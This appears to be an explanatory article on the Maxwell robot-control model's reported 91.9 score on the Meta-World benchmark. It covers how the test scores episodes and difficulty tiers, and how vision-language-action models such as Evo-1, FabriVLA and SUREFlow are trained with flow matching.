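# The Maxwell robot model and its score on the Meta-World benchmark

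## What was announced, and the terms needed to read it

Maxwell is an artificial-intelligence model for controlling robots. Researchers under Wu Bin (武斌) and Wang Shaojiang (王少将) built it at the Institute of Industrial Artificial Intelligence, which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In September 2026 the institute reported that Maxwell had scored 91.9 out of 100 on Meta-World, a test in which a simulated robot arm attempts 50 tasks such as opening a door, pulling out a drawer or carrying an object. That was more than any model had reached on Evo-SOTA, a public ranking of such results. (The company doubleAI has a code-execution model of the same name, which is a different system.)

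### The announcement

The news came out on 17 September 2026 in China Science Daily, a newspaper that the Academy oversees. Zhao Guangli (赵广立, 2026) reported in *自研Maxwell具身大模型，破机器人权威榜单纪录* ("Home-grown Maxwell embodied model breaks the record of an authoritative robot ranking") that Maxwell succeeded in 2,305 of 2,500 attempts, with an overall success rate of 91.90%. On the tasks that the test classes as hard, it succeeded in 287 of 300 attempts, or 95.67%, which the article presents as a record for the ranking. The overall rate is lower than the 92.2% obtained by dividing 2,305 by 2,500, most likely because it averages four groups of tasks of unequal size.

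All of these numbers come from the developers. Zhao attributes the news to the institute, and the only opinions of the model in the article are from members of the team. Developers in this field usually run the test themselves, but they differ in how much they publish with the score. *Evo-World* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives a competing model's success rates in each of the four groups of tasks, its training schedule, including the learning rate, and the scores of versions with individual components removed. Zhao's article gives the success rate for one group and the model's size, about a billion parameters. It doesn't describe the training data or the test settings, and it mentions no technical paper.

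Foreign outlets took up the story around the beginning of October. A reader contributed *Китайская модель Maxwell возглавила мировой рейтинг нейросетей для выполнения физических задач* ("Chinese model Maxwell tops world ranking of neural networks for physical tasks") to Naked Science, a Russian popular-science site. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ published *Yapay zeka rekabeti kızıştı* ("The AI race has heated up"). Unlike Zhao, both name the runners-up, which were FabriVLA, from the Shenzhen company Youibot, at 90.0, and SUREFlow, from Kyungpook National University in South Korea, at 88.3. Both also contain much the same passage on how factory robots repeat fixed commands, which is not in the Chinese article. Both therefore probably draw on the same intermediate report, but neither identifies it, and Yeniçağ credits only its own news desk.

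Some of the coverage was less precise than Zhao's announcement. Zhao compared Maxwell's average over the four groups of tasks with the scores of the models listed on Evo-SOTA, and wrote that Maxwell's was higher. The Naked Science post says that Maxwell "took first place" in an international ranking called Meta-World, which is actually the name of the test. It also gives 99.1% as Maxwell's success rate on LIBERO, a second simulated test, although Zhao had claimed that figure for only some of the tasks. Yeniçağ is more careful than Naked Science on one important point, because it reminds readers that all the results came from simulation.

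The 90.0 for FabriVLA matches the abstract of *FabriVLA* (2026), which appeared on 9 July. Islam, Peddapalli and colleagues presented SUREFlow in *SUREFlow* (2026) the same month. In October, Zhong and colleagues narrowed the gap at the top by reporting 91.1 for Evo-World, 0.8 points below Maxwell. Their table of competing models includes FabriVLA but not Maxwell. The highest success rate on the hard tasks in that table is 88.3%, so Maxwell's 95.67% would be a lead of more than seven points on those tasks, against less than one overall.

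### A nut, a peg and a score

Zhao reports that Maxwell moved a nut to a target post, among other things. Meta-World has a task of this kind called "assembly", in which the arm must pick up a nut and put it over a peg. Almost every term in the announcement is easier to understand with this task in mind.

The nut and the peg exist only in a simulation, a program that calculates from moment to moment where the robot arm and the objects are and what happens when they touch. *AnolisVLA* (2026) describes the arm in Meta-World as a simulated Sawyer, a one-armed industrial robot, at a table. According to a tutorial from the University of Hong Kong (HKU), the program controlling the arm sends the simulator four numbers at every step. Three move the gripper along the three directions of space, and the fourth opens or closes it. The simulator then returns a new observation of the scene and a signal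 for whether the task is done. To get the nut onto the peg, the program must use these commands to lower the gripper, close it on the nut, lift it, move it sideways, lower it again and open it.

The policy is the trained program that chooses those numbers, turning what a robot senses into its next movements. Islam and colleagues write it as π(*a* | *o*, *g*), the probability of the actions *a* given the observation *o* and the instruction *g*. Their observation consists of two camera images and the state of the robot's joints and gripper. For the nut, *g* might be the sentence "put the nut on the peg" and *a* the next stretch of movement. The same picture can require a different movement when the instruction changes, so a single policy can serve for many tasks.

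Zhao's article calls Maxwell a large embodied model (具身智能大模型). *具身智能的关键挑战和技术* ("Key challenges and technologies of embodied intelligence"), by Hao, Tang and Zheng of Tianjin University, defines embodied intelligence as the intelligence of an agent that interacts with its surroundings in real time through its own physical body and learns from perceiving and acting. Taken strictly, this definition excludes a simulated robot arm. In practice, researchers generally use "embodied model" for any large AI model that controls a robot body, real or simulated.

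The models that Maxwell overtook belong to a narrower class called vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Zhao does not specify whether Maxwell is also a VLA. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) describes the operating cycle of VLAs. The model processes the latest images and produces a batch of 10 to 50 movements, which the robot carries out one after another before the model processes new images. One well-known VLA, π0, runs once every half second, although the computation takes a tenth of a second or less. If the nut slips just after a batch has begun, the robot can't correct for it until the next batch.

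Such a policy learns from examples rather than from hand-written rules about nuts and pegs. Islam and colleagues describe learning from demonstrations as a dominant approach to robot manipulation. A demonstration is a recording of a successful performance of a task, including the camera images, the arm's positions and the movements that followed. Imitation learning adjusts the policy until its output for a given picture and instruction is close to the recorded movement. *AnolisVLA* describes a set of 2,500 Meta-World demonstrations across the 50 tasks, of which the model's developers used 2,000 for training and kept 500 to check and tune the model. The 2,500 in Maxwell's announcement is a separate figure that counts attempts in the test.

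A known weakness of imitation is that small errors in the movements add up over a long attempt, as Islam and colleagues point out. A policy can therefore drop the nut even when its demonstrations are excellent. If the gripper closes a few millimetres off centre, for example, the nut hangs at a slight angle. If no demonstration contains that position, the policy's next movement is likely to be less accurate than its last. By the time the arm reaches the peg, the nut may no longer fit over it.

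Each attempt at a task is called an episode (Zhao's article uses "trajectory", 轨迹). The simulator sets out the nut and the peg in some starting arrangement, the policy acts, and the episode ends in success or failure. The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed. *JevVLA* (2026), which covers another model of this type, reports results for each task over 50 episodes, so each episode counts for two percentage points. That model succeeded in 98% of episodes on assembly but only 36% on turning a dial, although the usual division of the tasks, reproduced in *ALAM* (2026), classes assembly as hard and turning a dial as easy. A model's average can therefore hide very uneven skills, and the difficulty groups are a rough guide at best.

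Zhao's article doesn't give Maxwell's results for each task, but the published totals give a possible range for the nut-and-peg task. The hard group in *ALAM* has six tasks, so 300 attempts would fit 50 episodes per task. Maxwell failed 13 times in that group. If all 13 failures were on the nut-and-peg task, its success rate there would be 74% (37 out of 50); if none were, it would be 100%.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring, so that different models' results can be compared. Maxwell's score belongs to the Meta-World setting MT50, in which a single program, called a policy, must do all 50 tasks, such as putting a nut on a peg or closing a drawer, depending on the instruction. Many papers summarize the results as a tier average. *One Token Per Frame* (2026) describes this as the plain mean of the success rates in the four difficulty groups, or tiers. Some of the rules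 vary between papers. The experiments in *One Token Per Frame* used 10 episodes for each task, while those in *JevVLA* used 50.

A leaderboard collects such scores in one table and sorts them. According to Zhao, the ranking includes results for models from Physical Intelligence, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Meituan, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Cambridge and the Toyota Research Institute, among others. Such a table can combine results from separate tests, although Naked Science describes these teams as taking part in the testing. A different leaderboard, Ai2's *Unified evaluation results for Vision-Language-Action models across robot simulation benchmarks*, warns that teams do not follow fully standardized procedures on every benchmark and that scores may not always be directly comparable.

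### What to ask of the number

A reader who knows these terms can ask specific questions about the score of 91.9. What must the arm do in Meta-World, when does an attempt count as a success, and what makes a task "hard"? How do developers prepare a model for the test, and does it train on the same 50 tasks that it is tested on? How do 2,305 successes become 91.9, and is a lead of 1.9 points over FabriVLA, or 0.8 over Evo-World, more than luck with the starting arrangements could produce? Who entered the scores in the Evo-SOTA ranking, and did the teams behind them run the test in the same way? Even a fair first place would leave open whether the model would still succeed with a different camera angle, a reworded instruction or a steel nut instead of a simulated one. What would the institute have to publish before anyone outside it could check the result?

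## How Meta-World tests a robot model

Researchers released Meta-World in 2019 to test programs that learn by trial and error, especially those that use their experience of some tasks to learn new ones quickly. Developers of VLAs instead usually train a model on demonstrations of all 50 tasks and then test it on the same 50. This keeps the arm and the objects but removes much of what made the test difficult in 2019.

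### The arm and its tasks

A physics engine called MuJoCo calculates how the objects in Meta-World move and collide. Every task uses the same simulated Sawyer arm and the same four commands. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), a revision of the software by a team that includes three of the original designers, distinguishes the tasks by what the arm must do. In some, such as closing a door, the arm only applies force to an object. In others, such as putting a nut on a peg, it must grip the object and move it. Opening a drawer combines the two.

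Many of Meta-World's 50 tasks require related skills. In four of them the arm presses a button, from the side or from above, with or without a wall in the way, so a policy that has learned one of these tasks already has much of what it needs for the other three. Another four tasks involve a door (open, close, lock, unlock), four a handle and four a sliding plate. The drawer, the tap and the window each have an opening and a closing version. Together, these seven families account for 22 of the 50 tasks.

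The position of the object or goal changes between episodes of a task, so memorizing a single movement isn't enough. The standard procedure uses 50 different arrangements for each task.

### One episode, step by step

In the nut and peg example, the simulator sets out the objects in one of the arrangements and sends the policy an observation. In the original form of the test, this is a list of 39 numbers, which McLean and colleagues break down. The first 18 describe the present: three coordinates for the gripper's position, one value for how far it is open, and seven values for each of two objects (three for position and four for orientation). If a task has only one object, the second object's seven values are zeros. The same 18 measurements from the previous step follow, and then the three coordinates of the goal. McLean and colleagues also give the policy a code for the task it should do.

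Such a policy doesn't need a camera image, because the list already contains the exact positions of the nut and the peg. VLA developers remove these positions from the input. LeRobot, an open-source library for robot learning from Hugging Face, includes a version of Meta-World in which the policy receives a camera image and only four numbers, for the position and opening of its own gripper, so it has to find the nut and the peg in the image. A VLA receives a written instruction instead of the task code.

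The policy then outputs its four numbers, each between −1 and 1. None of them turns or tilts the hand, so the policy never has to determine the angle at which to approach an object, which it would have to do on most real arms.

The simulator carries out each command over five small time steps before accepting the next, according to EnvPool, a library for running many simulations in parallel. An episode lasts at most 500 commands, though LeRobot's sample configuration sets the limit at 400. VLAs typically produce movements in batches of 10 to 50, so a model that carries out every batch in full can observe the scene between 8 and 40 times within the 400-command limit.

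After each command, the simulator sets a success flag to 1 if the arm has accomplished the task, or to 0 if it hasn't. The condition for success differs by task but is usually a maximum distance. In the code, the gripper must come within 5 centimetres of a target point for "reach", and the object must come within 7 centimetres of its target for "pick-place". For the nut-and-peg task, the centre of the nut must be less than 2 centimetres horizontally from the middle of the peg and lower than the top of the peg.

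The Farama Foundation now maintains Meta-World, and its *Evaluation* gives the rules for turning these flags into a score. An episode counts as a success if the flag is 1 at any point, even if it is 0 again at the end. If *f*ₜ is the flag after command *t*, the result of the episode is the largest value among *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*₅₀₀. The foundation's sample code stops the episode as soon as the flag is 1.

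This rule is lenient. The nut does not have to stay on the peg, and the gripper does not have to let go of it. An arm that lowers the nut into place succeeds even if it would have pulled the nut off again a moment later, which would be a fault on an assembly line. A policy that drops the nut can also pick it up and try again without penalty until the commands run out, and success at the 499th command counts as much as success at the 60th.

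The foundation's procedure has 50 tasks with 50 arrangements each, for a total of 2,500 episodes. Maxwell's announcement gives the same total, so its developers may have followed the procedure, at least in the number of attempts. Their headline figure of 91.9 does not follow it, because the foundation's metric is the plain average over all tasks and episodes, which would be 92.2 for Maxwell.

In the multi-task settings, a program is tested on the same 50 goal positions it was trained on, so it could score well without handling any new position. Whether this applies to Maxwell depends on the object positions in its training data, which its developers haven't described.

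### Old tasks and new tasks

Meta-World has several settings, which differ in how much of the test is new to the program. Each setting's name starts with MT, for multi-task learning, or ML, for meta-learning (learning how to learn), followed by the number of training tasks.

| Setting | Tasks in training | Tasks in the test | Goal positions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10 | 10 | the same 10 | 50 per task, the same as in training |
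| MT50 | 50 | the same 50 | 50 per task, the same as in training |
| ML10 | 10 | 5 others | 40 per task, all new |
| ML45 | 45 | 5 others | 40 per task, all new |

In ML10 and ML45, the program practices an unfamiliar task before it is scored. In the Farama Foundation's example, it practices for ten episodes per goal position, adjusts itself, and then runs three more episodes that count towards the score. The software also replaces the goal's coordinates with zeros in these settings, so the program has to learn through practice where the object should go.

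In 2019, existing algorithms could learn each task with its variations reasonably well, but they struggled to learn even ten tasks together. Meta-learning has also remained difficult for reinforcement learning. In 2025, McLean and colleagues called the performance of two standard methods on ML10 and ML45 modest.

MT50, the setting of Maxwell's score, has the most tasks, but none of the tasks in its test are new.

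### What imitation takes out of the test

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task, such as putting a nut on a peg, without demonstrations. After every command, the simulator returns a number called the reward, and the program adjusts itself to maximize the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program starts with more or less random movements and has to discover which ones lead to higher rewards.

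Meta-World's rewards give the robot some guidance. According to McLean and colleagues, the rewards in the first version of the benchmark led the arm through a sequence: open the gripper above the object, go down, close the gripper, lift the object, carry it to a point above the goal, and lower it. The developers wrote new rewards for a second version, aiming to let PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, master each task within 20 million steps, or 40,000 full-length episodes. PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

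Imitation learning removes the need for this search. The Farama Foundation's *Expert Trajectories* describes a hand-written program for each task that can solve the task and so supply demonstrations. A VLA trained on these demonstrations doesn't have to search for the step of opening the gripper before lowering it over a nut, because every demonstration includes that step.

The usual VLA test also doesn't measure how a program handles tasks it has never met, which interested Meta-World's designers most. Models that learn by imitation can be tested on this. *OSVI-WM* (2025), a model that learns from watching a single demonstration, was trained on 46 Meta-World tasks and tested on four others. Two of the four differed from a training task only by a wall. In "pick-place-wall", for example, the arm had to lift the object higher than in "pick-place" to get it over the wall. The other two reversed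 a training task. The model had practised closing a window and locking a door, and now had to open the window and unlock the door. The scene alone doesn't show which of two opposite tasks is required, so the model had to follow the demonstration.

MT50 tests some abilities even without new tasks. A VLA has to locate small objects in an image, which the original reinforcement-learning programs never had to do. It also has to choose the right behaviour out of 50 from a written instruction, and move precisely enough to get a nut over a peg from different starting positions. If Maxwell's developers trained it in the usual way, its score of 91.9 measures these abilities, but not how well it would do on a task outside the 50 or how much practice it would need to learn one.

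### Where the "hard" tasks come from

The announcement emphasizes Maxwell's score of 95.67% on the hard tasks. The "hard" label was introduced after the benchmark, when Seo, Hafner and colleagues (2022), in *Masked World Models for Visual Control*, sorted the 50 tasks into four tiers. They did this for experiments with a reinforcement-learning system that worked from camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. They trained the system on each task separately and allowed more training for the higher tiers.

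| Tier | Tasks | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (28) | press a button (4 versions); press the button of a coffee machine; turn a dial; open, close, lock or unlock a door (4); open or close a drawer (2), a tap (2) or a window (2); press or pull a handle (4); pull a lever; slide a plate (4); reach a point, with or without a wall (2); unplug a peg | 500,000 |
| Medium (11) | put a basketball in a hoop; move an object between bins; close a box; push or pull a coffee cup (2); hammer in a nail; insert a peg from the side; push an object past a wall; push a ball into a goal; sweep an object away or into a hole (2) | 1 million |
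| Hard (6) | put a nut on a peg; put a block into a hole; take an object out of a hole; pick up an object and place it elsewhere; push an object; push an object backwards | 2 million |
| Very hard (5) | put an object on a shelf; take a nut off a peg; push or pull an object with a stick (2); pick up an object and place it beyond a wall | 3 million |

The counts of 28, 11, 6 and 5 are correct and add up to 50. *One Token Per Frame* uses the same lists. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) reports experiments on all 50 tasks but puts only five in the hard tier, so its tiers add up to 49.

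Seo and colleagues list the tasks in each tier and the training budgets, but give no rule for assigning tasks to tiers. The budgets suggest that the tiers reflect how much practice a reinforcement learning program needed. Grouping tasks this way makes sense for reinforcement learning experiments, where a program may take a very long time to discover by chance how to push a bottle with a stick. The tiers are less informative about a VLA, which has seen demonstrations of the task.

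*ALAM* compares ten recent models, most of them VLAs, on MT50. Nine did best on the easy tier, but the order of the other three tiers varies. Four models did worst on the medium tier. One of them, SmolVLA, succeeded in 51.8% of episodes on medium tasks, 70.0% on hard ones and 64.0% on very hard ones. Another model, PAD, did better on the very hard tasks (87.2%) than on the easy ones (81.8%). A model can therefore have a high score on the hard tier and a lower one on a tier that sounds easier. Maxwell's average over the four tiers is below its 95.67% on the hard tier, so it must have scored lower on at least one of the other three.

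*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) sorts ten of the tasks differently from Seo and colleagues, using three groups based on visual difficulty, precision of movement and interaction with other objects. It rates locking a door as hard rather than easy, and pushing an object to a target as medium rather than hard. Only two of the ten tasks, pressing a button and closing a door, have the same label in both lists.

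*OSVI-WM* nearly reverses this order of difficulty. It classes unlocking a door and opening a window as hard test tasks, and placing an object beyond a wall as an easy one, although Seo and colleagues call that task very hard. Difficulty in *OSVI-WM* depends on how much a test task differs from the training tasks. A model that has practised all 50 tasks faces no difficulty of this kind, which matters when interpreting Maxwell's 95.67%.

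### Two versions under one name

Meta-World's software has changed since 2019, and for some years researchers compared results from different versions as though they came from the same test. The versions had different reward functions, the formulas that determine how much reward the program receives at each step. After users reported faults in these formulas, the developers overwrote many of them with new ones.

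People who followed the project knew about this. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) mentions the public discussion of the faults and cites the new rewards to explain why its results for standard methods differ from those in the original Meta-World paper. But a reader who saw only "MT50" in a table of results could not tell which rewards had been used.

The two sets of rewards differ greatly in scale. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, the old reward rises to around 1,200 per step, according to McLean and colleagues, while the new one ranges from 0 to 10 and has a similar range in every task. This matters when a single program learns many tasks at once, because the algorithms estimate how much reward will follow from each movement. McLean and colleagues think these estimates are probably more accurate when rewards are on a similar scale across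 tasks.

To measure the effect, they ran several algorithms with both sets of rewards, ten times each from different random starting points, and tested every task over 50 episodes. The table compares the success rates (in per cent) of three of these algorithms with those in the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE, one of the three.

| Setting and rewards | Soft Modularization | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
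| MT10, published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| MT10, old rewards | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| MT10, new rewards | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| MT50, published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| MT50, old rewards | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| MT50, new rewards | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

When both algorithms trained with the new rewards, Soft Modularization scored 1.7 points higher than MOORE on MT10. The published figures put MOORE almost 17 points ahead, but they compare Soft Modularization trained with the old rewards to MOORE trained with the new ones. PaCo's success rate on MT50 was 18.6% with the old rewards and 58.4% with the new ones, on the same tasks.

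The correction is less certain for MOORE on MT50. McLean and colleagues' main comparison has it at 65.3%, about level with Soft Modularization, but a second table in the same paper gives 72.0% with the new rewards, which would put it about six points ahead. The paper doesn't explain the difference. McLean and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the published results of a fourth algorithm, PCGrad. They got 45.8% on MT50, compared with 70% in the original paper, and they suspect that PCGrad's developers used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

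*Meta-World+* fixes the problem by including both sets of rewards and letting the user choose between them, so researchers can reproduce older results and state which rewards they used. It also updates the software to use a current version of MuJoCo's programming interface and Gymnasium, a widely used standard for connecting learning programs to simulations. Two new settings, MT25 and ML25, take less computing time than the large ones. Training on 25 tasks took 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor, compared with about 25 hours for 50 tasks. Users can now also create their own sets of tasks.

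VLAs trained purely by imitation never receive rewards, so the rewards can't have distorted a comparison between them. McLean and colleagues' more general advice still applies to these models, which is that researchers should state the version of the benchmark and run competing methods themselves instead of copying numbers from earlier papers. *ALAM*, for example, takes its scores for two competing models from the paper on a third.

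The camera position is also worth stating for a model that works from images. Seo and colleagues moved one of Meta-World's cameras so that one viewpoint would work for all 50 tasks, and published its new coordinates. *One Token Per Frame* still specifies one of these coordinates for some of its experiments. Zhao's article gives neither a software version nor a camera position for Maxwell.

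## How a model is trained for the test

To prepare a VLA for Meta-World, developers record demonstrations of the 50 tasks and choose a backbone, a model that has already learned from images and text. They then add an action head, which turns the backbone's output into movements, and train the result to imitate the recordings. Maxwell's developers have described very little of this process. Evo-1, FabriVLA and SUREFlow are three small models whose developers have described how they did it, and their methods differ at almost every step.

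### Recording the demonstrations

On a real robot, a person usually has to steer the arm through every demonstration. The Evo-1 team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several partners, recorded 100 such demonstrations for each of four real tasks, according to *Evo-1* (2025). In Meta-World, the hand-written expert programs control the arm instead. The team ran them 50 times per task, with the objects and goals in random positions, to collect 2,500 demonstrations. All the demonstrations of a task come from the same program, so they are probably more uniform than a person's and easier to imitate.

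Each demonstration also needs an instruction. The supplement to *Evo-1* lists a single sentence for each task, such as "Pick up a nut and place it onto a peg" or "Rotate a dial 180 degrees". Training therefore includes all 50 sentences used in the test, and they could serve as little more than task numbers.

The team then converted the recordings to a standard form by resizing every image to 448 by 448 pixels and padding each Meta-World command from four numbers to 24. The padding lets the same network also work with robots that have more joints. During training, the team altered the examples at random, a technique called data augmentation, so that the policy would depend less on their exact details.

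### The backbone and the action head

Evo-1's backbone is InternVL3-1B, which has an image encoder of 300 million parameters and a language model of 500 million. The encoder turns each image into vectors called tokens, which replace a marker in the written instruction so that the language model processes words and image as one sequence. Evo-1's developers chose this backbone because it had learned from images and text together from the start, whereas many earlier models were built by adding image processing to a finished language model. The developers kept only the first 14 layers of the language model because earlier research had found that the middle layers link images and words more closely than the last ones.

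The action head receives the output of the 14th layer and the robot's current state, and produces movements. The simplest method is direct regression, in which the head outputs one movement for each situation and training reduces the squared difference from the demonstrated movement. Islam and colleagues point out that this works poorly when the demonstrations contain several good ways of doing the same thing. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path hits the obstacle. Evo-1, FabriVLA and SUREFlow instead use flow matching, which can learn both routes.

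### Flow matching

In flow matching, a network learns to turn random noise into a movement step by step. Each training example combines a demonstrated movement *a* with a noise sample *z*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the notation of Islam and colleagues, a straight line connects the two:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*a* + *tz*

Here *t* is the flow time, which runs from 0 to 1 and has nothing to do with time in the simulation. At *t* = 0, *x*ₜ is the demonstrated movement, and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. As *t* increases, *x*ₜ changes at a constant rate:

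d*x*ₜ/d*t* = *z* − *a*

This rate is the target velocity. The network *f* receives the mixture *x*ₜ, the flow time *t*, and *s*, which stands for the encoded images, robot state and instruction. It doesn't receive *a* or *z* separately, and has to predict the difference between them. Training minimizes the squared error of this prediction:

*L* = E[ ‖*f*(*x*ₜ, *s*, *t*) − (*z* − *a*)‖² ]

E is the average over demonstrations, noise samples and flow times, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared errors over all the numbers that make up the movement. For each training batch, SUREFlow draws *t* uniformly between 0 and 1.

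During the test there is no demonstrated movement, only *s*. The policy draws fresh noise, treats it as *x* at *t* = 1, and follows the predicted velocity back to *t* = 0. With *N* equal steps, each step is:

*x*ₜ₋₁⸝ₙ = *x*ₜ − (1/*N*) · *f*(*x*ₜ, *s*, *t*)

The value of *x* at *t* = 0 is the movement that the policy sends to the arm.

### An example with one number

Suppose the movement is a single number, the sideways command that carries the nut towards the peg, and the demonstrated value is *a* = 0.6. If the noise sample is *z* = −1.0, the target velocity is −1.0 − 0.6 = −1.6. At flow time *t* = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × (−1.0) = 0.20. If the network receives 0.20 and predicts a velocity of −1.4, its squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, and training adjusts its weights to reduce this error. The noise and flow time will be different the next time this demonstration is used.

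The equation for the line can be rearranged to *z* − *a* = (*x*ₜ − *a*)/*t*. If all the demonstrations of this situation have the value 0.6, a perfectly trained network would therefore output (*x*ₜ − 0.6)/*t*. If the policy draws the noise value 1.4 during the test, the velocity is 0.8, and four steps of a quarter each lead from 1.4 to 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and finally 0.6. Every other starting value also leads to 0.6. Small errors in the network's predictions have a limited effect here because the later steps correct most of the earlier errors. If every prediction were 0.1 too low, the result would be 0.625.

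Suppose that half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on one side, with a command of 0.6, and half on the other, with −0.6. Direct regression would learn the average, 0. In flow matching, the ideal velocity at a given *x* and *t* is the average of *z* − *a* over all pairs of noise and demonstration that could have produced that *x*. The table shows the steps of a policy with this ideal velocity, starting from a noise value of 0.5.

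| Flow time *t* | *x* | Ideal velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.420 |
| 0.50 | 0.270 | 0.164 |
| 0.25 | 0.229 | −1.313 |
| 0 | 0.557 | |

At first *x* moves towards 0, because pure noise contains no information about which side to take. Later, a positive *x* is much more likely to come from a demonstration with 0.6 than from one with −0.6, so the velocity changes sign and *x* moves up to 0.557. A start at −0.5 would end at −0.557. The starting noise determines which of the two routes the policy takes, and the policy doesn't end up in the middle. The large steps cause the remaining gap of 0.043 from 0.6. With the 70 steps SUREFlow uses, the gap would almost disappear.

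Each Meta-World task has only one expert program, so the programs probably give a policy few such choices. Flow matching may therefore have a smaller advantage over direct regression on Meta-World than with human demonstrations.

Evo-1 uses the same method with the flow time reversed, so that noise is at 0 and the movement at 1. The target velocity becomes *a* − *z*, and the policy adds each step instead of subtracting it. Its developers keep the flow time between 0.02 and 0.98 during training to avoid numerical problems at the ends.

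### From one number to a batch of movements

In practice, *x* is a list of numbers. Evo-1 generates 50 movements at once, so for Meta-World the list contains 200 meaningful numbers, which change from noise to commands together.

The backbone has to process the images and the instruction only once per batch, because they stay the same while the noise changes. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which describes a VLA with 552 billion parameters, uses the same backbone output for all four integration steps. But the action head has to run at every step, and *MambaAct* (2026) points out that these repeated runs can take up most of the computing time even when the backbone is compact. *MambaAct* therefore replaces the action head of π0.5, a successor to π0, with one less than a tenth of the size. The average success rate on LIBERO over three training runs rose by 1.08 percentage points.

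SUREFlow feeds the noisy movement into its main network alongside the encoded images, the robot state and the instruction, rather than separating the two parts in this way. The main network therefore has to run 70 times for each result. That would take a lot of computation with a backbone of several billion parameters, but SUREFlow has only 179 million parameters in total.

### Three small models

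The table shows the main differences between the three designs.

| | Evo-1 | FabriVLA | SUREFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.77 billion parameters | backbone of about 1 billion parameters | 0.179 billion parameters |
| Images and text | InternVL3-1B, with 14 language layers | InternVL3.5 | an image encoder for each of two cameras and a separate text encoder |
| Producing movements | flow matching with cross-attention | flow matching with gated self-attention | flow matching with a Mamba network and a correction of uncertain movements |
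| Training | two stages | one stage | 300 passes through the data |

### When to train the backbone

A new action head starts with random weights, so early in training its errors provide little useful information about how the backbone should change. Adjusting the backbone in response to them can damage what it has already learned about images and words. Evo-1's developers avoid this by freezing the backbone at first, leaving its weights unchanged. For Meta-World, they trained only the action head and its connection to the backbone for 10,000 steps, and then the whole model for 65,000. They used eight A100 graphics processors, a batch size of 16 and the same learning rate in both stages.

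To test the idea, the developers also trained a version in a single stage. The two-stage version had higher success rates in all four of Meta-World's difficulty tiers. They also compared attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the model's output. The two-stage version's maps still highlighted the relevant objects after training, while the single-stage version's maps were more scattered. The success rates are better evidence because the published maps cover only a few scenes.

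Other work supports the concern about the backbone. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that simply attaching an untrained action head considerably slows training and harms the transfer of knowledge from the backbone. *Evo-Depth* (2026), which adds a module for judging depth, also starts with the backbone frozen and trains the new parts in steps before training the whole model. ScaleVLA's developers never train the backbone, which also saves computing time because they can calculate its output for each demonstration once and reuse it throughout training.

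*FabriVLA* instead trains the pretrained backbone and a randomly initialized action head together in one stage. The model scored 90.0 on Meta-World, against 80.6 for Evo-1. Two-stage training is therefore not necessary for a high score, but it may still help, since FabriVLA's newer backbone and different action head could explain its higher score. Meta-World is also a poor test for damage to a backbone's general knowledge, because it contains no unfamiliar tasks or instructions.

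### Connecting images to movements

The two models also differ in how the action head uses the backbone's output. Both use attention, an operation in which each element of a sequence receives information from others, weighted by content. Cross-attention gives the movements information from the images and the instruction, while self-attention gives them information from each other, so the 20th movement in a batch can depend on the 19th.

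Evo-1's action head uses only cross-attention, and all its layers receive the output of the same backbone layer. Its developers compared this design with three others on LIBERO-Long, a group of ten longer tasks. One alternated cross-attention with self-attention, another used the output of several backbone layers, and the third mixed the noisy movements in with the backbone's output. All three did worse, and the developers think this is because these designs interrupt the flow of information from the backbone to the movements.

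FabriVLA nevertheless includes two features that resemble ones Evo-1's developers rejected. It has self-attention between the movements, with a gate that controls how much of the result passes on, and it adds the output of shallow backbone layers to give the action head more spatial detail. Evo-1's developers had tried self-attention without a gate, and middle and deep layers rather than shallow ones. Their results show which variant worked best within Evo-1, but they are weak evidence of what works in a different model.

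### Correcting uncertain movements

SUREFlow uses two small ResNet-18 image encoders and the text encoder of CLIP, an older image-and-text model, instead of a large image-and-text backbone. Each image encoder turns one camera's picture into a single token, and the text encoder turns the instruction into another. These tokens, the robot state, the flow time and the noisy movement then pass through five layers of Mamba, a type of network that processes a sequence in order while updating a compact internal state. Mamba's computing time grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, while that of a transformer, the more common type, grows with the square of the length because attention compares every element with every other. SUREFlow's sequences are short, however, so using Mamba probably saves less computing time than keeping the network small does.

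Islam and colleagues note that Mamba Policy, an earlier model that also uses a Mamba network, scored 76.8 on Meta-World, compared with 88.3 for SUREFlow. They attribute the difference to the way SUREFlow deals with uncertain movements.

For each number in a movement, SUREFlow predicts not only a velocity but also how far off that velocity is likely to be. If *r* is the error in the velocity and *u* is this second output, training adds the following term to the usual loss, with a weight of 0.001:

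*r*²/e*ᵘ* + *u*

A large *u* makes the first part smaller but the second part larger, so the network can't reduce the loss by always predicting a high uncertainty. The sum is smallest when e*ᵘ* = *r*². Over many examples, *u* therefore approaches the logarithm of the average squared error in similar situations.

Once the policy has generated a movement, it checks *u* for each number. Wherever *u* exceeds 0.9, which corresponds to an expected squared error of about 2.5, it subtracts a further small multiple of the predicted velocity, and it repeats the procedure three times. The correction can make the calculation more reliable, but because it happens before the arm moves and uses no new camera image, it can't respond to a nut that has just slipped.

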